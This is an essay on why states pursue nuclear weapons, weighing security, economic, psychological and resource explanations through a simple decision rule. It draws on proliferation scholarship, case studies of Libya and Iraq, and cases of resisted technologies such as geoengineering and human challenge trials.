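Sanctions hurt some people in a state more than others. An exporter may go bankrupt while a factory owner who no longer faces foreign competition does better. Solingen uses this difference to explain why governments respond differently to the same international pressure.

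Solingen's *Author's Response* restates her argument that outward-looking leaders show restraint because they keep power through economic growth, and the bomb would damage their trade, investment and reputation. Inward-looking leaders have less to lose, and a nuclear programme may even help them. Solingen's lecture slides describe such a programme as a large technical bureaucracy beyond the reach of normal budget controls and a source of nationalist myths, whether or not it produces anything. In the rule, the same sanctions might give S a value of 50 for one government and 5 for another.

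This account fits East Asia well, where the security model predicted a chain reaction. East Asia Forum's *What explains nuclear choices in East Asia* (2017) notes that many people expected North Korea's nuclear progress and China's rise to make other states in the region seek the bomb, but this had not happened. The article applies the economic explanation only to the period since the NPT took effect in 1970.

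The effect of open economies is hard to separate from the effect of American protection, because Japan and South Korea have both. Debs and Monteiro raise two other objections. First, Solingen allows that an outward-looking government may still seek the bomb if an inward-looking neighbour does, which makes foreign threats important again. Yet South Korea did not seek one when North Korea built its arsenal in the 2000s. Second, they ask why some inward-looking regimes got the bomb while others, such as Iraq and Libya, never did. This has little bearing on who tries, since Iraq and Libya both ran programmes.

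Hymans doubts that leaders decide whether to go nuclear by weighing advantages and disadvantages, because he thinks the consequences are too uncertain. In his view, leaders who choose the bomb do so out of fear and pride. Those most prone to this, whom he calls *oppositional nationalists*, see the bomb as an absolute necessity. They feel little solidarity with a foreign rival and rank their own nation high compared with it.

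He tried to measure these attitudes by analysing how Australian prime ministers portrayed the outside world in thirty years of foreign policy speeches. He identified two of them, John Gorton and William McMahon, as oppositional nationalists. Gorton was the only one of the prime ministers studied who tried to get the bomb, and McMahon tried to stop him. The result is promising, but evidence from one country is far too little to establish the theory.

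One could fit fear and pride into the rule by giving an oppositional nationalist a very high V, but the rule would still predict that a large enough penalty stops the attempt. In the example above, the poor state gives up if its expected penalty rises from 10 to over 30. If a leader sees the bomb as an absolute necessity, penalties of that size should make little difference. Evidence on how such leaders respond to sanctions could help decide between the two accounts.

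Debs and Monteiro reply that leaders' fears must have some connection to their countries' real enemies and allies. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why McMahon and Gorton, who governed Australia within a few years of each other, disagreed about the bomb.

### How threats, power and allies combine

Debs and Monteiro think earlier security theories failed because they looked at the threatened state alone. Its enemies may attack to stop it from getting the bomb, and its allies may protect it or threaten to leave. In their theory, a state is willing to build nuclear weapons only if the security benefit is greater than the cost of the programme. It also needs what they call opportunity, which means that no enemy can credibly threaten a preventive attack, rather than that the state has enough money and technology. Three conditions affect willingness and opportunity:

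- **The level of threat.** A state in a safe region gains too little from nuclear weapons to justify their cost.
- **Military strength compared with its enemies.** A weak state would gain more from the bomb, but its enemies can attack its programme more cheaply. A strong state is harder to attack but has less need of the bomb.
- **The reliability of its allies.** An ally's protection makes the bomb less useful. It also discourages enemies from attacking, which makes a programme safer to run.

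An ally's protection makes success less valuable to a state but more likely, so partial protection can make an attempt more likely than no protection would. Suppose a threatened state values success at V = 100, with a project cost of C = 20 and an expected penalty of 10. Its enemy would probably bomb the programme, so the chance of success, p, is only 0.2. The state's expected gain is pV minus the cost and the penalty, which comes to −10, so it doesn't try. If it then gains a half-reliable ally, V falls to 70 but p rises to 0.6, because the enemy is now afraid to attack. The total becomes +12 and the state tries. If the protection becomes fully reliable and V falls to 10, with p still at 0.6, the total is −24 and the state stops.

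According to the theory, a state under serious threat can get the bomb if it is strong enough to deter a preventive attack or has an ally that it does not fully trust. Debs and Monteiro report that no state has acquired nuclear weapons without seeing itself as highly threatened, and that no weak state has acquired them without a powerful protector. They therefore reject the common idea that the bomb is the weapon of the weak.

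Those patterns concern success, and the theory is less convincing about who tries. Iraq and Libya both started programmes despite being weak and exposed to attack. Debs and Monteiro allow that a state may hope to keep its programme secret, but this makes attempts much harder to predict than successes. They also count a threat as serious if the state perceives it as serious, so the leaders' attitudes that Hymans studies could also matter. And military strength depends heavily on money and industry. The theory therefore gives less support for ranking incentives above resources than its emphasis on security suggests.

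A state's decision could change while its resources stay the same. According to Perry World House's *East Asia's Nuclear Drift*, the region's renewed interest in nuclear sharing, which ties allies more closely into a common deterrent, reflects a fear that American protection in its old form may no longer be enough. If that fear grows, V rises for states that have long had the means to build a bomb.

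### A recent defence of the security model

Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that domestic politics and norms cannot replace security as an explanation, because security concerns influence both. He returns to Sagan's own cases. After China's 1964 test, India's prime minister asked the superpowers for nuclear guarantees and told his chief nuclear scientist to shorten the time needed to build an explosive. Argentina's defeat in a war with Britain helped bring down its military government, and the country then moved to democracy and gave up its nuclear ambitions. Ukraine insisted on written security assurances before it gave up its weapons.

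Farago's best new case is Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini, its first Supreme Leader, regarded nuclear weapons as contrary to Islam and cut back the country's nuclear programme after the 1979 revolution. Iran resumed the programme in 1984, during a war in which Iraq used chemical weapons and the great powers helped Iraq. Security concerns seem to have outweighed a norm held by the most powerful man in the country.

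Farago's North Korean case is less persuasive. In 1994 Kim Jong-il agreed to freeze the nuclear programme in return for security guarantees and economic aid, although his military opposed the deal and it conflicted with the official ideology of self-reliance. Farago treats this as a security decision because economic collapse threatened the regime. But a leader who gives up a weapon to save his economy and stay in power acts much as Solingen would expect. If "security" includes the regime's economic survival as well as deterring a foreign army, it can explain both building the bomb and giving it up, and it is hard to think of a decision that would count against the explanation.

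Sagan and Farago also ask somewhat different questions. Farago shows that security concerns were present in cases where Sagan emphasised other causes, while Sagan wants to know which cause best explains what a government did and when. India, for example, could have feared China throughout the 1960s and still have tested in 1974 because of a quarrel between scientists and politicians. They disagree about which incentives matter, but neither thinks that wealth or industry explains which capable states tried.

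### Tempting technologies that few pursued

A stronger objection to the claim that incentives decide who tries comes from outside nuclear weapons. Some affordable technologies with enormous benefits have attracted almost nobody, or have spread far more slowly than their benefits would suggest.

The research group AI Impacts, which studies the future of artificial intelligence, collects cases of this kind. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. A clear case would show that people sometimes refuse a large gain for reasons other than self-interest. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger.

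#### Geoengineering

One form of geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. A country that received a twentieth of the lowest benefit would gain $50 billion a year, five times the highest cost. Resources are not the obstacle, and on these figures even a selfish government should be interested.

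The timing partly explains this. In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts expects benefits on this scale only by mid-century, when today's leaders will be out of office. The lack of research is harder to explain, since small experiments are cheap and could show whether the method is safe. AI Impacts attributes it to opposition from climate scientists and activists. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. This suggests that many scientists had been interested but worried about what their colleagues would think.

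#### Nuclear power

Many countries have blocked or slowed the building of nuclear power stations. AI Impacts estimates that this has led to the loss of up to tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. Italy banned nuclear power. AI Impacts says safety rules in the United States have made plants about ten times as expensive to build.

Many of the lost benefits would have gone to people who breathe cleaner air, and an electricity company cannot charge them for it. The company pays for the safety measures, while politicians face frightened voters. Restraint also made the technology less attractive over time, because building fewer plants gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so costs stayed high. C in the rule therefore depends partly on politics, and a country that seems unable to afford a technology may have made it expensive by opposing it.

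#### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. AI Impacts thinks such trials could have brought forward covid vaccines by more than a month, saving many thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars. The first covid challenge trial began only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in ordinary trials.

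AI Impacts explains this mainly by the incentives of regulators and ethics boards. They are blamed if they approve a trial and a volunteer dies, but they get little credit if it goes well and no blame for deaths caused by delay. Suppose a board expects credit worth 1 if a trial succeeds and blame worth 200 if it goes wrong. If the chance of success is 99 per cent, the expected value of approval to the board is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200, or about −1, so the board does better to refuse, however many lives the trial would save. A company that defied the regulators would lose its standing among doctors and perhaps its business.

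### Do these cases refute the claim?

They refute one version of it, in which people pursue whatever would benefit society most. But the value to society is often very different from the value to the person who decides. AI Impacts's biggest reason for doubting that the cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is unclear who could have captured the benefits. For example, a vaccine maker might have earned little extra by selling its product two months earlier, because demand was not changing fast.

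But some of the gains would have gone to the people making the decisions. Drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials, and health agencies exist to save lives. AI Impacts concludes that social norms can create strong reasons not to pursue a technology, especially when regulations back them up. For a company facing fines or public disgrace, those norms are part of S.

Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many more technologies that people delayed or abandoned. By his count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Maas also mentions the mechanised sawmill, which English businesses avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned it. The sawmill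 example fits the decision rule, since people respond to the penalties they expect, even if those penalties do not exist.

Maas thinks we underestimate how common restraint is, because unbuilt technologies leave few traces and people later assume that abandoned projects could never have worked. He concludes that people have shown more restraint than rational interests alone would lead one to expect. His list cannot establish that, because it contains only cases of restraint. Without a matching list of technologies that people went on to build, we can't tell how often people hold back. Many of his examples also have ordinary explanations, such as cost, political infighting or a better alternative. He attributes only a few to genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure, and a government that worries about its standing or public opinion is still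 looking after its own interests.

None of these cases supports the view that resources decide who tries, because the actors who held back were mostly rich governments and large companies that could easily have paid for a first attempt. But if we explain every refusal by a hidden penalty, we can't test the claim that incentives decide who tries. We need separate evidence of the penalty, such as a law, a licensing decision or the treatment of someone who broke the rule. Such evidence largely exists for nuclear power and challenge trials, since regulators had the power to stop them.

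Geoengineering research is the least certain of the three. Some scientists probably avoided it to protect their careers, but others may have thought it was wrong. Moral conviction affects a person's willingness, but it isn't a gain or penalty that comes from their situation. It can also change other people's situations, because a scientist who refuses to do an experiment on principle may criticise a colleague who does it or vote against funding it.

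## Resources: what an attempt requires, and how that has changed

The cost of an attempt, C in the decision rule, has fallen greatly since 1945. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project had about 12,000 workers at its wartime peak. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), comparing it with a small modern plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build such a plant, and Kemp writes that it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

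Most of the states that set out to build a bomb after 1970 never got one. They needed money, but also technical skill, materials and equipment, and the ability to run a large research programme. A shortage of any of these might keep a state from trying, or might only make the attempt slow and likely to fail.

### Kemp's study of the gas centrifuge

A gas centrifuge is a spinning machine that enriches uranium for reactor fuel or bombs. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, asks whether this technology is still hard enough to limit which states can make nuclear weapons.

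He studied the history of centrifuge programmes, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and read once-secret American and British government studies. To judge what a basic programme needs, he looked at the technology itself and at how many people early teams had, how well trained they were, what tools they used and how long they worked.

Kemp's counts vary a little. The paper's abstract mentions twenty countries, while MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with him, mentions 21 programmes, though the two numbers may not conflict, since a country can have more than one programme. In a chapter for Sokolski's collection *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), Kemp writes that 14 of the twenty countries developed centrifuges good enough for weapons without foreign help. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, gives the number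 as 13, but either figure is about two-thirds of the total.

The early centrifuge teams were very small. The American and British programmes both started in 1960 with engineers who had modest educations and knew almost nothing about centrifuges. Neither had more than 15 technical staff, but both had designs ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia's team started with three people, never exceeded six, and took almost six years to get a working group of machines. Programmes without foreign help whose dates are known took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to reach a design ready for mass production.

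Kemp considers mass production a bigger but easier job, which unskilled workers can do after some training. He estimates that the centrifuges for a small plant would cost less than $10 million in 2012 dollars, and that the buildings and other equipment might cost more than the centrifuges. These estimates are consistent with a total of about $20 million.

He concludes that nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or export-controlled goods. The barrier faded in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* quotes him explaining that the technology needed for nuclear weapons has stayed the same while the abilities of ordinary states have steadily grown. Tools that were the best in the world in the 1950s later became commonplace.

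The figures for staff, time and cost cover only part of an attempt. The 25 months end with a machine ready for production, and the $20 million pays for an enrichment plant but not for making a bomb. Engineers also have to get many centrifuges to work together. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a 1960 study by the company Union Carbide, which counted this work as an important part of the time needed for a plant.

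The twenty countries in Kemp's chapter all succeeded in acquiring centrifuges, so we can't tell from their average how often such efforts fail. Several of them, such as Sweden, Italy and Japan, had strong industries, and 15 engineers can do more in a country with many good suppliers. China and India, which were much poorer when they began, are better evidence that a developing country can succeed.

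Many of the countries with centrifuges have not built nuclear weapons. Kemp's chapter lists 11 that began centrifuge work, at least officially, to make their own reactor fuel. Six of them (the Netherlands, Germany, Australia, Sweden, Italy and Japan) have never built a bomb. Kemp thinks many of the governments with centrifuge programmes knew the machines would also give them the option of building weapons.

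Kemp told MIT News that most such states seem satisfied with having the option. He thinks that, without a serious threat, they value their trade and security ties with countries like the United States more than a bomb, and that many also see doing without one as part of being a responsible country. These explanations are plausible, but Kemp says the causes of restraint lie outside his study. His study does show that some of these states could enrich uranium and still did not build weapons, so something other than a lack of enrichment technology stopped them.

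### Money, skill and equipment

George Tenet, a former CIA director, claimed that anyone with $100 million could become a nuclear power. Hymans replies in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) that Iraq spent about ten times as much in the 1980s and did not get a bomb. He also finds that the states that succeeded had a lower average income per head when they started than those that failed.

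This suggests that a lack of money rarely stops a state from starting a programme, and that wealth does not ensure success. It doesn't mean that poverty helps. Some of the states that failed, such as Libya and Iraq, were oil exporters, and income per head is a poor measure of what a government can spend if, like China's, it rules hundreds of millions of people.

A shortage of skilled people causes more trouble, but a government can start without them and hire foreigners or send students abroad. However, skilled people can leave. Hymans describes how Yugoslavia's president, Tito, ordered a nuclear weapons project in 1974, after many young Yugoslavs had trained in Western nuclear laboratories. Thousands of scientists and engineers, including several important members of the original nuclear team, moved to the West for better careers. Some of those who kept working for Yugoslavia used their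 foreign contacts to try to restrain the military programme. The programme gradually declined.

A leader without good scientists may also be unable to recognize one. Hymans gives the example of Juan Perón, Argentina's president, who hired the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter to achieve controlled nuclear fusion, though not for weapons. Perón announced that the project had succeeded, but Richter had misread his own experiment. By backing Richter, Perón lost the support of Argentina's real physicists.

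Of the resources an attempt requires, materials and equipment have changed most. In the 1950s enrichment took huge plants that only countries with large nuclear programmes managed to build, so a lack of equipment could stop an attempt before it began. If Kemp is right, a state that cannot import centrifuges today can make simpler ones. Export controls still matter, but they mostly delay states rather than keep them from starting. They force a state to develop its own machines and solve the problems itself, and they make the best centrifuges harder to get.

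Buying equipment can even slow a programme down. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor in 1975 and later sold them to other states. Kemp writes in Sokolski's collection that the designs were incomplete, that the machine they described was advanced and hard to make, and that Pakistan would probably have progressed faster on its own. Relying on a supplier also makes a programme easier to end. Syria apparently relied on North Korea for the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, and could not rebuild it alone.

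### The ability to run a research programme

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans finds that later nuclear weapons projects were slower and failed more often than earlier ones, which would be surprising if the weapons had simply become easier to build. He uses a list by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way of states whose leaders decided to make a dedicated effort to get the bomb. He removes Argentina, which he thinks never had a weapons project, and adds Yugoslavia and Syria.

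| | Begun before 1970 | Begun 1970–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 7 | 10 |
| Succeeded | 7 | 3 |
| Abandoned | 0 | 6 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1 (Iran) |
| Average time to success | about 7 years | about 17 years |

Hymans warns that all such lists are unreliable because governments hide their nuclear work and researchers disagree about what counts. He adds that other lists show the same trend.

The fall in the success rate is probably not due to chance. Leaving out Iran, ten of the 16 projects succeeded. If the starting date made no difference, the chance that these ten would include all seven early projects would be about 1 in 95. The increase in the time taken is much less certain because it depends on only three cases. South Africa took 5 years, which was less than the average for the earlier period, while Pakistan took 18 and North Korea 29.

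Hymans blames the decline on management. Building a bomb takes many careful, committed scientists and engineers, and he argues that they perform best when they control their own work. The American, British and French projects gave them that freedom, and so did the Soviet project, even under Stalin. Most later attempts came from developing countries, many of which have what he calls *neopatrimonial* institutions. In such a state, a "big man" rules, and little stops him from interfering in technical decisions or promoting flatterers over experts.

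According to Hymans, the more such a leader wants the bomb, the more he tends to interfere. If so, a strong incentive (V) can reduce the chance of success (p) in these states, although the two are separate in the decision rule.

China seems to contradict Hymans's theory, because it was poor, isolated and ruled by Mao Zedong, yet it tested a bomb in 1964, after nine years. Hymans replies that General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project, protected his scientists from politics. The test came three years ahead of schedule and two years before Mao began the Cultural Revolution, which sent top scientists to work on pig farms. This account explains China's success well, but it also shows how flexible the theory is. If one capable general can overcome bad institutions, we can't predict from a country's institutions alone whether its project will fail.

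The NPT is the obvious rival explanation, since it took effect in 1970, just when the success rate fell. Hymans argues that it doesn't explain the slowdown, which was already clear in the 1970s and 1980s, because inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s.

A more serious weakness in his figures is that projects can end for reasons unrelated to management. South Korea gave up its programme under American pressure, a war ended Iraq's, and Israeli bombs apparently ended Syria's. Of the six abandoned projects, that leaves Libya's, Yugoslavia's and Brazil's. South Korea's project lasted only eight years and Syria's six, about as long as a typical early success took, so even good management might not have let them finish before anyone intervened.

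Kemp agrees that organisation matters, and told MIT News that the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research and development programme. But he thinks this will hold back only a small group of states, naming Libya and possibly Iraq, whereas Hymans expects trouble in most developing countries.

### Libya

The Libyans started with almost nothing, but the oil boom let them buy what they needed, according to The New York Review of Books. Hymans dates their programme from 1970 to 2003, which makes it the longest failure on his list.

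*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) draws on archives and fieldwork to describe Libya's nuclear weapons programme from inside. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, dismantled most of the state's institutions in the 1970s. The country trained too few scientists, so it hired foreigners, many of them from Egypt. Some of the Egyptians went on strike during the 1977 conflict between Egypt and Libya and apparently won better conditions. Libyan scientists often did not come to work, but the government could hardly dismiss them because it had so few. They spent the 1980s trying to make centrifuges and produced none.

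Libya then tried to get past these problems by buying a complete kit for a large centrifuge plant and the design of a nuclear explosive from Khan's network. Hymans reports that when inspectors came to remove the equipment after Gaddafi gave up the programme, they found much of it still in its packing crates. According to Braut-Hegghammer, staff left equipment unopened partly because they feared the country's unsteady electricity supply would break it.

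These discoveries bear on an explanation by the political scientists Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, who wrote in a 2007 article that Libya gave up because it lacked the capacity. The accompanying *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke 2006) distinguishes having a weapons programme from having weapons.

They are right that Libya lacked the ability to finish, as the unopened crates show. But it had lacked that ability for 33 years without giving up, and near the end it had more equipment than ever, so this weakness alone cannot explain why Gaddafi stopped in 2003. Kemp points to the major sanctions relief, a little help with peaceful nuclear work and better relations with former opponents that Libya got in return.

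The Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* reports that Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the last head of Libya's nuclear programme both thought the programme was five years from being able to produce a weapon. That was unrealistic, but if Libya's leaders believed it, they thought they were giving up a bomb they would soon have. The two men had a reason to exaggerate, since the estimate made Libya's concession look larger. Other officials said the programme had not amounted to much and that Libya had done well out of the deal.

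### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had both money and scientists, so its failure is harder to explain. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor made Saddam Hussein more determined to get nuclear weapons. In 1985 his leading scientists promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but according to Braut-Hegghammer nobody was willing to tell Saddam.

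When the scientists could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency, headed by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil. Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of the weapons programme. Kamil threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but never did. He also ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere. In August 1990 Saddam invaded Kuwait, and the war that followed ended the programme.

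Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about how close Iraq had come to building a bomb. Hymans emphasises that it had produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, and none of the highly enriched uranium a bomb needs. He also thinks Saddam had already lost faith in his scientists, since Saddam invaded Kuwait without waiting for a bomb and later made top nuclear staff stay in their buildings as human shields. Braut-Hegghammer believes the programme was starting to make progress and that, without the invasion, Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s.

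Kemp's research gives Braut-Hegghammer's view some support. He names Iraq and South Africa as the only two countries whose foreign help was good and early enough to speed up their centrifuge work. But better machines do not fix an organisation in which nobody reports bad news, and we cannot know what would have happened in the 1990s without the war. If she is right, weak organisation delayed Iraq by several years, and it ran out of time because Saddam decided to start a war.

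They also disagree about what went wrong inside the programme. Hymans says leaders interfered too much. Braut-Hegghammer finds that scientists in both countries mostly ran the work without interference from their rulers, who knew too little to supervise them. *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, a summary of her book by CISAC, a Stanford research centre, says that weak institutions make both close control and ordinary oversight difficult. Leaving scientists alone, as Mao mostly let Nie do, could improve a dictator's chances if interference is the problem, but would worsen them if the problem is a lack of oversight.

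### From "nearly all can" to "incentives decide"

If nearly every state can build a centrifuge, then whether a state starts a nuclear weapons programme now depends mostly on its incentives rather than its resources. A government needs little more than a budget and a few engineers to begin, and almost every government has those. Libya started with hardly any scientists, and North Korea with few resources of any kind.

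The dates in Hymans's list also suggest that easier technology does not by itself produce attempts. Six projects began in the 1970s, three in the 1980s, none in the 1990s and one in the 2000s. According to Kemp, the technical barrier was gone by the end of the 1980s. If it had been holding many states back, new projects should have become more common after that.

This reasoning applies less well to finishing a project than to starting one. Of the nine projects begun since 1970 whose outcome is known, six ended without a bomb. The way projects were organised probably explains some of those failures, and organisation varies a great deal between states even if access to technology does not.

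But a government that expects to fail may decide not to start. The poor, threatened state in the earlier example would try only if its chance of success was above 0.3. Three of the nine projects begun in 1970 or later succeeded, a rate of 0.33, which is just enough. A state with the same cost and expected penalty that valued the bomb at 60 instead of 100 would need a chance above 0.5. It would try if it expected the success rate of the projects begun before 1970, all of which succeeded, but not if it expected that of the later ones.

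Some of the decline in new projects could therefore reflect a lack of organisational ability rather than a lack of interest. The list can't show how many governments considered a programme and decided they would never finish it. Cheaper technology, by contrast, makes new projects more attractive. It lowers their cost and also the chance of being caught, because a small plant is easier to hide than a large one.

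A low chance of success deters only leaders who know about it. Saddam and Gaddafi understood little nuclear science and heard only what their scientists chose to tell them. In the autumn of 1990, Kamil told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of having nuclear weapons, which was false. If this is typical, the rulers with the worst chance of finishing a programme are among the least likely to realise it, and weak organisation will stop more of them from succeeding than from trying.

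## Which states started nuclear programmes: the statistics and the cases

Saddam and Gaddafi tried to get the bomb despite poor chances of success. Two cases are too few to establish how often states in their position try, so political scientists have looked for a wider pattern in data on most of the world's states, including the many that never tried.

### Having a programme and having weapons

Jo and Gartzke's 2007 article, *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, bears most directly on the second claim because it treats trying and succeeding separately. It predicts whether a state has a nuclear weapons programme in a given year and, in a separate analysis, whether it has weapons. The data cover 4,697 country-years from 1939 to 1992, where a country-year is one state in one year.

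They also distinguish two kinds of resources. Technical capacity covers what a bomb project itself uses, such as uranium, electricity and trained engineers. General economic capacity covers the strength of the economy as a whole.

Going from average technical capacity to the highest in the data raises the predicted chance of a programme from 4.6 to 18.8 per cent. A greater conventional threat, meaning danger from rivals' ordinary armed forces, raises it from 8.6 to 22.7 per cent. Both increases are about 14 percentage points. Technical capacity looks stronger in relative terms, since it multiplies the chance by about four and threat multiplies it by less than three. But the two calculations start from different baselines, and there is no obvious way to decide how large an increase in technical capacity is equivalent to a given increase in threat.

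General economic capacity has no statistically significant effect on whether a state has a nuclear programme, meaning chance alone could easily produce a link as strong as the one in the data. It does have a significant effect on whether a state has nuclear weapons. We would expect this if economically weak states start programmes about as readily as strong ones but get weapons less often.

Jo and Gartzke also tested whole groups of variables at once. For whether a state has a programme, the opportunity variables score 61.2, the status variables 53.8 and the security variables 8.6. Between groups of the same size, a higher score is stronger evidence that a group has some effect. But these groups contain different numbers of variables, and a larger group scores higher by chance alone, so the scores are not a ranking. By the usual standard, 8.6 would be significant for a group of three variables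 but not for a group of four.

Status also overlaps with power, since the states that count as major or regional powers tend to have big economies, many engineers and serious rivals. A high score for status could reflect a desire for prestige, the means to pay for a nuclear programme, or the threats that powerful states face.

In these results, incentives and some kinds of resources both help predict nuclear programmes. Technical capacity predicts which states have a programme about as well as threat does, but general economic strength adds little to a prediction of which states attempt one.

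The study also measures whether a state had a programme in a given year, rather than whether it started one. A state that ran a programme for forty years therefore counts forty times, while one that gave up after six years counts six times. This gives extra weight to the great powers, which kept their programmes going and had plenty of technical capacity throughout.

### Income and industry

Singh and Way's *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, published three years earlier, distinguishes between exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. Singh and Way, too, found that states were more likely to become nuclear powers if they were more economically developed, had more industrial capacity or faced greater threats.

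The link with income may not be linear. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) reuses many of Singh and Way's variables and finds that the risk of acquiring weapons rises with income per head and then falls. His coefficients imply a peak at about $5,500 to $6,300 in 1996 dollars, depending on the version of the model. A 2020 study suggests that risk also peaks at middling technical capacity.

Wealth makes an attempt easier but less attractive, so attempts may be most common among states of middling wealth. A model that assumes a straight-line relationship between wealth and attempts could miss this peak.

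### Help from abroad

A state can also get technical capacity from a foreign supplier, which neither earlier study measured. Kroenig, a political scientist, collected data on *sensitive nuclear assistance*, which he defines as helping a state design or build nuclear weapons, supplying it with a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The definition excludes ordinary reactors, missiles and bombers.

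He finds that twelve states received help between 1945 and 2000. China received it from the Soviet Union, Israel from France, and Pakistan from France and then China, and all three built the bomb. Japan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria and Libya also received help but have not built one. North Korea received help too, and tested its first device in 2006, after his data end. By 2000, a quarter of the recipients had acquired nuclear weapons, compared with about 4 per cent of the other states in his data.

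Such help can cover almost everything a programme needs. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers watch French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967.

China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. This is compatible with Kemp's doubts about the value of the centrifuge designs Khan stole, because those designs did not come with people who knew how to use them.

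Kroenig uses a hazard model to estimate the risk that a state without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year. With other variables held constant, receiving sensitive nuclear assistance multiplies that risk by about 8. Having enough industrial capacity to produce steel domestically and generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity multiplies it by about 31.

He concludes from this that the ability to build nuclear weapons explains their spread better than the desire for them. He suggests that almost every state would gain from having the bomb, so desire varies too little to explain much. Many capable states abstained, which counts against this suggestion.

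His figures also support the ranking less than he implies. By his coefficients, having a lasting rivalry with another state multiplies the risk by about 11, which is more than assistance does, and a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state cuts it by over 80 per cent. He calls the support for desire "modest" mainly because these estimates are uncertain. The 95 per cent range runs from about 2 to 28 for assistance and from slightly below 1 to over 150 for rivalry, so the data are consistent with rivalry having no effect or a very large one.

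Kroenig studies which states acquire nuclear weapons, not which ones try to, but he reports similar results when he uses exploring or pursuing them as the outcome. When he looks only at the 18 countries that had a programme, assistance still multiplies the risk of getting the bomb by more than 4, and industrial capacity still matters greatly, but rivalry and alliances are no longer statistically significant. This suggests that resources strongly affect which of the states that try will succeed. It is weak evidence about which states try, because the comparison leaves out the states that want the bomb least.

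The finding about assistance depends on very few cases. It holds if Kroenig removes any one of China, Israel and Pakistan from the data, but not if he removes any two. He also presents Egypt as a state that wanted the bomb for decades and failed because nobody would supply it, yet his list of recipients includes French reprocessing help to Egypt in 1980.

### Civil nuclear power

In a 2017 article, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that people have overstated the danger that nuclear power will lead to weapons programmes. The spread of nuclear power stations should be dangerous if technical capacity leads to such programmes, and Victor Gilinsky, a former American nuclear regulator, warned that a nuclear energy programme offers the "quickest, cheapest, and least risky route" to the bomb.

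Miller accepts that an energy programme makes a state better able to build weapons. But the programme also draws attention to the state's nuclear work, so other governments are more likely to discover a secret weapons project. It also makes sanctions more painful, because a country that depends on imported reactors and fuel can lose them. In the decision rule, the energy programme raises p and lowers C, but raises q and S. The state becomes more likely to try to build weapons only if the first two changes outweigh the last two.

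Kroenig also found that states receiving foreign help with ordinary research and power reactors seemed somewhat less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, though the link was not significant in every version of his analysis. He suggests that the NPT's central bargain may be working, with states giving up the option of a bomb in return for help with nuclear energy.

Other kinds of civil assistance may be riskier. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) examined projects since 1972 under the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help. It found that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, were substantially more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Unlike most of Kroenig's results, this one directly concerns whether states try to get weapons, and it suggests that easier access to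 the right technology can encourage attempts.

### Which comes first

The recipients may have asked for fuel-cycle help because they already wanted a bomb. The same problem affects any study that uses technical capacity to predict nuclear programmes. A government that has decided to build a weapon trains physicists, looks for uranium and seeks foreign suppliers, often before outsiders know of the decision. Capacity then appears in the data before the decision that led to it.

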